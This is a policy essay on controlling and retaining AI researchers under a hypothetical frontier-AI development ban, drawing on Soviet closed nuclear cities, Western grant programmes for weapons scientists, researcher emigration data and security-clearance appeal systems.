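The money ran out after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Nuclear experts went months without wages, and the better-stocked shops lost most of their advantage, as Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, reports. The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear and three missile cities, some of which Western researchers could not enter. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), which published the study, gives these findings for the nuclear cities:

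- more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month
- 58 per cent of experts had to take a second job
- 89 per cent of experts said living conditions had worsened since 1992
- 14 per cent of experts wanted to work outside Russia

The survey is better evidence of hardship than of emigration. People can say they want to leave without trying to, and experts with access to secrets may not have told an interviewer about serious plans to emigrate. Western governments were worried enough about emigration to pay for civilian work in the cities.

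Newspapers began to call the towns "Beria reserves" and demanded that the government open them. But in official polls in 1989 and 1999, the people of Ozersk chose to keep their city closed, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. The first poll took place before the Soviet collapse, so the hardship of the 1990s can't fully explain why residents wanted the city closed.

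Safety was part of the attraction. One former resident told the museum that he was shocked when he first saw a beggar, at the age of six, on a trip to another city. Other residents were proud that the state trusted them. According to Bellona, an environmental group, many places had applied to the government for closed status by 1996. The hope of federal money was probably one reason.

Polls of long-term residents of the closed cities are weak evidence about how new arrivals would feel. People who disliked the restrictions had more reason to leave or never to come, and the long-term residents had grown used to a bargain that the state had kept for decades.

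### Los Alamos and its gates

American scientists at Los Alamos also lived behind a fence during the Second World War. It was almost ten feet high, and residents had to register their travel plans. Piccolo (2022) recounts in *Guarding Science* that the physicist Richard Feynman liked to leave through the gate and return through a hole in the fence, until the guard noticed that he kept going out without coming in. The fence could not stop the spy Klaus Fuchs, because he was authorized to be inside.

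Los Alamos was secret for little more than two years, until the world learned in August 1945 what it had built. Within months the authorities dropped the travel restrictions on residents, but visitors needed an invitation until 18 February 1957, when the government opened the town, partly because guarding the gates cost too much.

Some Los Alamos residents objected to opening the town, citing the "safety of children and grandmothers". Managers at Oak Ridge, which had enriched uranium for the wartime project, had met strong resistance when they opened their town in 1949. In *Los Alamos Notes Little Effect From Opening Its Gates*, McClenahan recounts that a newspaper visited Los Alamos less than three months after the gates came down and found little effect. Soviet residents were therefore not alone in wanting to keep the fence, and people's fears about losing it were a poor guide to what would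 happen.

The wartime scientists had reason to expect that their confinement would end with the war. Some of Sarov's first scientists also hoped to leave after testing a bomb, but the government wanted more and better weapons, so the city became permanent.

Los Alamos became an open town in 1957, but its laboratory kept designing nuclear weapons and guards still checked badges there. An AI agency could likewise secure a building where people do controlled research and leave them free to choose where they live and who visits them at home.

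### Paying experts not to work

Soviet weapons scientists accepted isolation partly because they had important and interesting work to do. Under a development ban, authorities would watch AI researchers to stop them from doing the work they were best at. The ban would take away the sense of purpose, colleagues and equipment that made Sarov attractive to a physicist like Sakharov.

A government could try to make up for this with money. Paying each of the 5,000 people on the hypothetical register $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion a year, before any spending on housing or guards, and some frontier researchers earn far more than $500,000. Voters might tolerate the expense in the first years of a ban, but a later government might cut the payments while keeping the restrictions. Russian nuclear staff were in roughly that position in the 1990s, although they still had work to do looking after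 weapons.

The researchers would also have little bargaining power. Stalin's officials tolerated Sakharov's refusal to join the party because they needed a hydrogen bomb. A state that sincerely wanted to end frontier AI research would not have that reason to tolerate a difficult engineer. It could use some of the experts for inspections or safety research, but probably not all 5,000.

Their families would lose freedom too. If each expert brought a partner and one child, the sites would hold 15,000 residents, two-thirds of whom had never done restricted research. Children would grow up under supervision because of a parent's former job, as they did in Ozersk.

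### A team ready for whoever controls it

One advantage of closed sites is that inspectors can count people in a single town more easily than they can follow thousands of them through ordinary jobs, and foreign officials could notice quickly if someone disappeared.

But a town full of frontier engineers also gives a government most of what it needs to build a frontier model. If the government decided to cheat, the engineers could meet freely, unlike the staff of most secret programmes. It could expel the inspectors, bring in chips and start work with a complete team. If the same engineers were scattered among banks, hospitals and universities, officials would first have to find and persuade them, and any of them might refuse or warn someone.

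The person in charge of such a site would also have unusual personal power. Beria ran the atomic programme and kept great influence over the police and the prison camps that supplied the programme's labour. The scientists depended on him for their funding and safety. An official who ran an AI town would control its guards, as well as the homes and income of the people best able to build a dominant AI system. Engineers who received an illegal order would find it hard to refuse, and even harder to tell anyone outside the site.

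Joint control by rival states would reduce this danger. American and Chinese inspectors could both have the right to enter at any hour and speak to residents in private. But the host government would still have its own police around the site and could keep the experts if the treaty collapsed.

It would therefore be safer for everyone if most people on the register lived and worked in ordinary towns, in ordinary jobs. The case for a guarded site is much stronger for a few dozen people doing controlled research or protecting unreleased weights, provided that they volunteer, go home at night and can resign. The law should also set a date for closing the site. Russia's nuclear cities have kept their fences for more than three decades after the Soviet Union ended, and many residents have been among the strongest supporters of keeping them.

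## Keeping experts from moving to states outside the ban

If the people on a register live in ordinary towns, some will eventually move abroad. Most of these moves would not harm a development ban. An engineer who leaves California for a job at a London bank stays within reach of inspectors and the law, provided Britain has joined the ban. But a few good recruits might enable a state outside the ban to build what the ban forbids. This is probably the greatest strategic risk for personnel controls, and harsh controls can increase it.

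Governments have tried both pressure and payment to influence where experts work.

### German specialists and A. Q. Khan

At the end of the Second World War the victors competed for German scientists, both to use them and to keep them from one another. The Allied Alsos Mission, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, captured nuclear scientists so that the Soviet Union could not recruit them. Britain held ten of them in a country house for about six months. The United States brought over roughly 1,600 German specialists in the programme later known as Operation Paperclip. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists in a single operation and sent them east by train, with several thousand relatives.

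The Soviet Union kept most of its German rocket engineers apart from the main programme, consulted them on copies of the V-2 missile and later designs, and sent them home in the 1950s. The United States gave Wernher von Braun's team permanent jobs and citizenship, and the team later led the development of the Saturn V moon rocket. Scher and colleagues see Paperclip as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. But the Germans came from a ruined country under occupation, so the American offer had little competition. The number of captured experts also didn't decide the rocket race, since Soviet engineers launched the first satellite after most of the Germans in the Soviet Union had gone home.

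The move of one Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, mattered much more. From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered Pakistan's prime minister his help, and at the end of 1975 he went home with copied designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers. He soon ran Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

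Khan could not have done this without money and staff from Pakistan and parts from European companies. A separate Pakistani government agency also worked on the bomb itself. Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design from his network but had little of the equipment working when it gave up its programme in 2003. An expert's arrival is most dangerous if the new country also has engineers, money and suppliers.

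The Khan case is a good argument for stopping individuals based on specific evidence about them. Dutch officials already suspected Khan before he left, and had moved him to less sensitive work. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. A travel ban on all centrifuge engineers would not have corrected the authorities' choice not to act on the information they had about him.

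### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The Soviet collapse left far more experts short of money. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which would pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research. It began work in March 1994, and a similar centre opened in Ukraine. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* report that more than 76,000 scientists had received its grants by December 2017. They received $569.4 million in total, or about $7,500 each.

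The centres could pay scientists well with little money because Russian wages were so low. Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day tax-free on the centres' projects, when the average Russian wage was about $4, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office. The projects included cancer drugs, reactor safety and environmental clean-up.

The review also found weaknesses. The centres' officials estimated that the Soviet Union had left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists. About 6,500 of them, or 9 to 22 per cent, worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of those spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. The scientists' own governments approved the proposals and certified who counted as a weapons scientist. Four biological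 institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach some of the scientists Washington was most worried about.

The US Department of Energy ran a parallel programme, which had trouble paying the right people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 of the programme's projects, involving about 6,450 scientists. More than half had never claimed any weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department said it had helped create 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs but had not checked the figure. One institute credited with 350 jobs told the auditors it had employed 160 people, mostly part-time. The department also had no plan for ending the programme, although a senior Russian official said the country's scientists no longer posed a risk.

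Some critics thought the aid did harm, and one told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the grants achieved. The ISTC's head replied that the centre had helped create a civilian research community in a country where 85 per cent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. Russia later left the programme, and in 2015 the centre moved to Kazakhstan. A programme that pays experts in another country can continue there only with that country's permission.

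### Whether the grants kept anyone at home

The best evidence on the effect of the grants comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked them whether they would consider working in countries that the United States feared were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and about a fifth said they would. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Ball, lists the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. It reports that 12 per cent of the scientists who had received a Western grant were willing to go, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not.

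If the grants caused the whole difference, funding 100 scientists made 13 of them less willing to leave. At the ISTC's average of $7,500 a person, that would be about $58,000 for each of those 13, which is very cheap.

But the grants may not explain all of the difference. Scientists with Western contacts were probably more likely to win grants, and they may already have been less interested in moving to North Korea. The American programme behind the ISTC paid for the survey. The sample left out the nuclear weapons cities because Russia's atomic ministry kept the survey researchers out of its institutes. Respondents also said only what they would consider doing, which is far short of actually moving. Two other findings are relevant to a ban. People who had done weapons research were no more willing to go than their colleagues, and most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers'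 right to work abroad.

Actual departures are harder to count. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

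Experts could also sell their knowledge without leaving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that foreigners were increasingly coming to institutions in the former Soviet Union for training in weapons-related technology. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. An AI agency that counted only emigrants would miss such training, as well as advice given by video call.

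### The China Initiative and the scientists who left

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative against economic espionage from 2018 until February 2022. Nearly 90 per cent of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage, according to Fortune (2024).

It also affected many researchers who were never taken to court. *Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, combined a survey of 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent with data on the addresses scientists gave in their papers. According to a summary by ICAS, a Washington think tank, 72 per cent of those surveyed did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States. Forty-five per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants, according to a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a university centre on China's economy. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond,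 so these percentages could be too high for the whole group.

About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent. AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023) says the rate of departure has risen by 75 per cent since 2018, but departures were climbing well before then. ICAS's figures show growth of about 9 per cent a year from 2010 to 2015 and 11 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021. China was also offering bigger research budgets throughout the period, and the pandemic disrupted travel towards the end of it.

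Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, tried to separate the effect of political tension from these other trends by comparing changes in one group over time with changes in a similar group, a method called difference-in-differences. The rate at which ethnically Chinese researchers left the United States rose by 10 per cent, and the productivity of those in the country fell by 8 to 11 per cent. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Formal policy changes could not explain all of this, and Flynn and colleagues attribute it to a feeling of hostility.

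A 10 per cent rise in the departure rate is fairly small. If 100 people a year would have left the illustrative register of 5,000 anyway, ten more would leave. A ban could have a larger effect, because a register would impose duties on everyone listed, whereas the China Initiative prosecuted only a few people, though it frightened many. A 75 per cent rise would mean 75 extra departures a year.

There is also some evidence of departures in computer science, though it is weak. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) studied 1,078 American computer science professors of Chinese descent and found that about half had started after 2018, which it treats as a sign that older colleagues had left. But it also reports that the group had grown by around 10 per cent a year since 2000. At that rate, about 49 per cent would have seven years' service or less even if nobody had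 resigned.

### Where AI researchers come from and where they go

A ban would restrict an unusually mobile group. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. If the same share applied to the roughly 4,000 people on the register who work for American companies, about 2,800 of them would have been born or educated abroad. Many of them could live and work in another country without a visa.

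China educates a large and growing share of AI researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that researchers who took their first degree in China made up 29 per cent of a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and nearly half in 2022. Just Security puts the share at 38 per cent in a different sample, from several conferences in 2024. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the NeurIPS authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

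Top researchers of Chinese origin already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3 per cent a year, over a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays.

A count of departures would give a leading researcher the same weight as a junior one, and some of the ten who went to China were very capable. Yang Zhilin, who had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download. Another returnee founded a start-up, two took senior jobs at technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

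Fewer AI experts also seem to be moving to the United States. The Next Web reports an 89 per cent fall since 2017. This doesn't mean that researchers already there have left, but a country that attracts few newcomers will slowly lose its share of experts. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey of young scientists in the United States, in which the share who thought they were likely to stay in the country fell by 21 percentage points in six months. Those are intentions, and many of the scientists may never move.

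Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that large technology companies in Silicon Valley often pay two or three times the Chinese level (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026). She said researchers still return to China because they can now do frontier work there and because many Asian staff find it hard to get promoted in the United States. If both countries banned development, frontier work would no longer be a reason to return.

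The press reports on China's travel controls give no figures for engineers who left early to avoid them. The controls could also discourage people from coming back. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave again. A state party to the development ban that adopted exit bans would face the same problem with its citizens abroad, some of whom might otherwise have come home and stopped doing frontier research.

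### A hundred departures a year

Given the loss that Sheehan and Zhuang measured, it is reasonable to assume that 2 per cent of the people on the register would leave their country each year. In the first year, 100 of the 5,000 would leave. If the critical group numbers 150 and its members are no more likely to leave than anyone else, three of them would be among the 100. After ten years at the same rate, about 915 of the original 5,000 would have left, including 27 of the critical 150.

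Most of those moves would not weaken the ban. Ten of the 13 researchers who left American institutions went to China, which would be a party under the MIRI draft. American officials might object for other reasons, but the researchers would still face the same research restrictions and inspections. Only three of the 100 people moved to any other country in six years, or 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 25 people on the register would do so each year, some of them to countries like Canada or Britain that might well have joined the ban.

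The ban would change these numbers. Until now, a researcher who wanted to build frontier models had little reason to leave California for a small country with few chips. After a ban, that country might be the only place where the work was legal. Moving there would appeal most to the people most committed to frontier research, so the critical group could easily leave at a higher rate than everyone else.

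How much experts could achieve in a state outside the ban depends on the hardware available there. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's ceiling on training in about 12 days, while the 16 H100s that an owner could keep unmonitored would take two years. At 2025 prices the cluster's chips would cost around $31 million, so almost any government could afford them if it found a seller.

An agency should pay more attention to groups of former colleagues who choose the same destination than to the total number of people leaving. If 95 engineers take ordinary jobs in party states and five members of the critical group move together to a non-party state with 1,000 unmonitored chips, the group of five is the emergency. If they moved instead to a country with only a handful of chips, they could still invent new methods but would have trouble testing them at scale, and foreign governments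 would have time to respond.

### What it would cost to pay people to stay

Paying every person on the register $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what the ISTC paid in grants over more than two decades. The payment is lower than the $500,000 suggested for people in closed towns because these engineers could live where they liked and take other jobs.

If the payments roughly halved departures, as Western grants roughly halved the willingness to leave in Ball and Gerber's survey, 48 people would leave each year instead of 100. The state would spend about $29 million for each person who stayed because of the money. If only 3 per cent of those people belonged to the critical group, it would spend nearly $1 billion a year for each critical person it kept.

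The effect would probably be smaller than that, because an AI expert's alternatives are much better than a Russian physicist's were. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025) describes nine-figure pay packages and a reported Meta offer to one researcher that could have been worth more than $1 billion over six years. One year of that offer would cover the retention pay of about 550 people. A ban would lower this pay in party states, since companies there could not legally use these skills, but a wealthy non-party state could still offer as much as it liked.

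Concentrating the money would make more sense. Paying each of the 150 most critical people $5 million a year would cost $750 million, half as much as paying everyone $300,000 a year. The agency would first have to identify them, and people who just missed the list would be annoyed. The agency could hold part of each person's pay in a fund until they had complied for five years, which would give them a growing reason to stay.

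The Energy Department's experience suggests that any such programme needs strict rules on who qualifies, because people with doubtful claims to expertise would apply and employers would support them. A government might also enrol its ordinary engineers and keep its best ones for a secret project, as Russia's defence ministry kept its biologists away from the ISTC, so foreign inspectors should be able to ask why a well-known researcher has never been enrolled.

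### Giving experts other research to do

Pay does not replace interesting work. The ISTC provided both, and an AI programme could do the same by employing former frontier researchers on safety research, medical AI or better ways of verifying the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention the ISTC as a model for helping experts who lose their jobs because of the agreement. Many researchers would probably prefer a demanding job at $300,000 to being paid the same to do nothing, and the public would get useful research for its money.

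These jobs should be full-time. A scientist who spent four months a year on an ISTC project had eight months for other work, and nobody on the American side knew what that work was. The jobs should also be spread across many employers, because a pretraining team that stayed together on approved projects could return to forbidden work as quickly as a team in a closed town.

Some redirected research would keep researchers practiced in dangerous skills. An engineer who improves cancer-detection software may use few of the skills needed for a very large training run, while one who tests methods for detecting secret training would need to understand those skills well. The second engineer is more useful to both the ban and a violator, which is a reason to pay such people well and vet them carefully. Far fewer than 5,000 people would be in this group.

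The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that countries which pay for someone's training could attach conditions, such as a cooling-off period before certain jobs, repayment if the person leaves, or reports on later employment. These conditions are milder than an exit ban, and people can accept or refuse them before the training starts. A repayment clause would have little effect on someone whose new employer could make the repayment.

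### Visa bans and pressure on host states

Party states could refuse entry to anyone who worked on a forbidden project abroad, which would take very little money or effort. The MIRI draft lists such visa bans among the steps to try before military action. The threat would matter most to people with parents, children or property in a party state. Citizens generally have a right to come home, so the equivalent threat for them would be the risk of prosecution.

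Threatening experts with prison or exile for joining a forbidden project also discourages them from returning. An engineer who came to regret joining might stay to avoid either punishment. Party states could promise a visa and immunity to anyone who left such a project promptly and described it to inspectors. Some people would abuse the offer, but each person who accepted it would weaken the project and reveal something about it.

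Governments can also use visas to attract experts from non-party states. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made up to 750 American visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked in nuclear, chemical, biological and other high-technology fields. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) recommends visas and a welcoming climate to keep AI talent in the United States and away from China. Under a ban, 750 visas could be enough to admit most of the frontier engineers in a small non-party state. Recruiting them would be harder if the party states had just restricted the movements of their own researchers.

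Pressure on the host government can limit the resources experts find when they arrive. Under the MIRI draft, states in the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. Companies in those countries could still rent monitored chips located in member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might end this too if necessary. Economic sanctions could follow, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

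Pakistan's case shows that such pressure can be short-lived. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment plant that Khan ran. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help against them. In 1981 it agreed to a new aid package worth $3.2 billion, and Pakistan continued enriching uranium. A non-party state that controlled an important shipping route or supplied a lot of oil might expect similar treatment.

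| Measure | Approximate cost | Effect on a possible leaver | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention pay for all 5,000 | $1.5 billion a year | Gives them more to lose | Mostly pays people who would have stayed |
| Redirected research jobs | Similar pay, plus equipment | Offers purpose and colleagues | May keep frontier skills in practice |
| Visa bans | Little money | Threatens contact with home | Discourages people from coming back |
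| Pressure on host states | Lost trade and diplomatic support | Makes the foreign job less useful | Gives way when governments need the host |

Controlling chips should come first, because it makes every expert who leaves less useful to the host state, including those the agency never identified. The next most useful measure would be well-paid research jobs for a few hundred people, which would cost perhaps $100 million to $1 billion a year, depending on salaries. Paying everyone on the register is hard to justify unless far more than 2 per cent of them begin to leave. Visa bans cost little enough to be worth adopting anyway, as long as people who abandon a forbidden project can still come home.

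## Giving people a way to challenge decisions

Any agency that vets or restricts thousands of people will misjudge some of them, like the 799 innocent people flagged in the polygraph example. A misjudged engineer needs to know what the agency believes about them and to be able to respond to someone who did not make the first decision. People who expect a fair hearing also have less reason to emigrate before the controls reach them.

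### The case against Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him 24 charges. The first 23 were about his ties to communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before 1946, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about being approached on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The commission had known most of the older material when it cleared him in 1947.

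A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. His lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb troubled the majority, who thought it had discouraged other scientists. The commission upheld the result four to one, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its majority said he was entitled to his view of the bomb and based the decision on his character and associations instead, so the grounds changed after the hearing had ended.

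The procedure favoured the government throughout. Board members spent a week reading the FBI's file with the commission's lawyer before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyer could not read it because he had no clearance. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to the commission.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, finding that the commission had broken its own rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its summary of the case that the commission's ruling had nothing to do with mishandling secrets and appears to have been aimed largely at discrediting him. It was reasonable to ask about his 1943 lie, but by then the lie was ten years old and officials had already weighed it.

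Under a development ban, an engineer could lose access to sensitive work for arguing publicly that the ban is a mistake, much as Sakharov lost his for speaking out. An AI agency would need a rule that lawful opinions are not evidence of unreliability, and another that it cannot change its grounds for a decision once the hearing has closed.

### Appealing a clearance decision in the United States

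For employees of defence contractors, an appeal now goes through the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' articles, and the trade guide *DOHA Hearings* describe the main steps:

1. The Pentagon sends a statement of reasons listing its concerns.
2. The applicant answers in writing and may ask for a hearing.
3. An administrative judge gives at least 15 days' notice, hears evidence and witnesses, and decides.
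4. The losing side can appeal to a panel of three, which accepts no new evidence.
5. The panel can reverse the decision or send it back if the judge made an error of law or fact or ruled arbitrarily.

An applicant who loses can apply again 12 months after the judge's decision. Military and civilian employees have a separate process, in which the agency head appoints a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

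The process can be slow. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00026* (2026), the applicant received the statement of reasons on 27 March 2025 and the appeal decision eleven months later, on 26 February 2026.

There seems to be no official reversal rate. National Security Law Firm's *The Numbers Look Clear* puts the success rate before the appeal panel below 10 per cent, and sometimes near 5 per cent, with better odds at the hearing. The firm sells representation at these hearings, and its figures are rough. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, counted 627 DOHA cases in one year and reported that most of the original denials stood. An office about the size of DOHA could hear all 799 people wrongly flagged on the AI register if they all appealed.

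The independence of those who hear appeals is still an issue. According to ClearanceJobs (2026), a Pentagon legal opinion in June 2026 ended a hearing programme run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency because the agency also carries out the investigations. An AI agency that interviewed researchers and then judged their appeals would have the same conflict of interest.

### What Egan stops courts from reviewing

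The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) largely keeps outsiders from deciding whether a clearance denial was correct. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that repaired nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and a gun offence, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking. He received written reasons, saw the evidence, replied and had an internal appeal. The Navy kept him on full pay until it dismissed him, before the internal appeal board had ruled.

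Justice Blackmun, writing for a five-to-three majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, held that no one has a "right" to a security clearance. The civil-service board that hears dismissal cases could check whether the Navy had denied one, whether it had followed the required procedure, and whether Egan could have moved to a less sensitive job, but it could not review whether the denial was justified. Blackmun reasoned that deciding on a clearance means predicting behaviour, which takes security expertise, and that officials should resolve doubts against the applicant. The three dissenters objected that the Navy had dismissed Egan without any hearing on the merits, and that protecting secrets did not require this.

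Later rulings widened the effect of *Egan*. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a lawsuit in an ordinary federal court. In *Berry v. Conyers*, the full Federal Circuit accepted agencies' argument in 2013 that *Egan* also covered "sensitive" jobs, including some that involved no access to secrets. It is less clear whether a court may hear a claim that a denial was discriminatory or violated free speech. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls this question a recurring source of confusion.

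Courts are more willing to make agencies follow their own procedures. In July 2026 a divided appeal court told the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The agencies had fired them for their involvement in diversity and accessibility assignments. In August the government asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). Former frontier engineers could similarly face penalties for work that was lawful when their employers assigned it.

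*Egan* need not govern an AI ban. Blackmun's opinion left room for Congress to provide fuller review, and it rested largely on the president's authority over government secrets. A licence to do private research, or permission to visit a parent abroad, does not give access to such secrets. Judges might still defer to the government, so a ban's sponsors should write review on the merits into the statute. In September 2026, for instance, a divided court accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). That case concerned a company, so it is only a loose guide to how judges would treat a person.

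### Special advocates in Britain

In a closed material procedure, British judges can consider evidence that one side never sees. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, argues on the excluded person's behalf for more disclosure and challenges the evidence that stays secret. *Proceedings under the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011*, the court rules for cases about restrictions on terrorism suspects who may have no conviction, requires a minister to get the court's permission to withhold material. The minister also cannot rely on that material at a contested hearing unless a special advocate has been appointed.

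The special advocate can talk freely to the excluded person only before reading the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs permission to communicate with them, according to the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). An engineer accused of renting chips for a forbidden project might have a simple explanation that the advocate doesn't know to ask for.

The system also depends on lawyers whom the government has to support. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) attributes the refusal to poor support and to the government's failure, for a year and a half, to respond to the recommendations of an official review. The government responded that May and accepted many of them. It was recruiting new advocates by 2025, according to the barristers'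 chambers 3 Raymond Buildings (2025).

A worse failure followed in January 2026, involving Rachel Toney, who was acting for a Guantanamo detainee suing over alleged British complicity in torture. She was making effective use of secret papers from an earlier case, and the intelligence services wanted them back. Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that government staff, including someone from the team representing the other side, went through the safe in Toney's chambers while she was away and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. Intelligence lawyers discussed reporting her to her vetting officer. Chamberlain found no improper motive for wanting the papers back, but identified five failings in officials' conduct. The government apologised and returned the material.

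An advocate may hesitate to press a case hard if the opposing side can question the advocate's clearance. In an AI regime, a court should therefore control the advocates' clearances, files and pay.

Secret evidence can also be false. A senior MI5 officer gave untrue evidence in a case against the BBC, misleading both the court and the special advocates. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, notes that this came to light only because a journalist had evidence of his own.

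Cases can last for years. In one case listed in the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), police applied for secrecy in January 2016 and the final judgments came in spring 2025. The report also shows that courts made 16 declarations allowing closed procedures in the 12 months to June 2025 and revoked none. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Motion What I Wrote* that nobody has asked a court to revoke a declaration since the law passed in 2013. Thompson has opposed the procedure from the start, but the official revocation figures support the point.

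### Eight tests for an auditor

An auditor with access to the files could judge an AI regime by the following tests.

| Test | What the auditor would examine | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A random sample of refusal letters | Letters cite national security but no facts |
| Time limits | The slowest cases as well as the average | Restrictions continue while files wait |
| Independent appeal | Who appoints the judges, and how often they reverse decisions | Investigators decide the appeals |
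| Pay while suspended | Payroll records | People resign before their hearing |
| Limits on other uses of data | A log of every search of the register | Immigration or tax officials search it for their own purposes |
| Refusals by nationality | Published numbers of applications and refusals | Large gaps that the files don't explain |
| Removal when knowledge is stale | Entries past their release date | Almost nobody leaves the register |
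| Expiry date | The statute and the latest renewal vote | Officials can extend their own powers |

A low reversal rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean careful first decisions or useless appeals. The auditor could give independent reviewers 100 past refusals mixed with approvals, with the outcomes hidden. If the reviewers approved 30 of the refused applicants but the appeal judges had reversed only five refusals, the appeals would be missing most of the mistakes.

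Differences in refusal rates by nationality need similar care. Suppose the agency refused 10 per cent of applicants from one country and 2 per cent of all others. Some of the gap might reflect ties to projects outside the ban, so the auditor should compare files that differ only in nationality. The agency could combine small countries in its published figures so that readers can't identify individuals.

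Paying people while they are suspended would cost little. If the agency suspended 100 people a year for six months each, and their salaries were $300,000 a year, it would pay $15 million a year. Engineers who still have an income are less likely to accept an offer from abroad, and paying the salaries itself would give the agency a reason to decide quickly.

If the agency keeps someone on the register past their release date, the person should be able to appeal against its reason for doing so.

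The controls have to expire on a fixed calendar date. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 as a wartime measure, under an Act that would lapse when the government declared the emergency over. The war ended in 1945 but the cards remained, and police used them for routine matters. Thompson describes how Harry Willcock, a motorist stopped for speeding in December 1950, refused to show his card to the officer. The judges upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the use of a security law for purposes Parliament had never intended. The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

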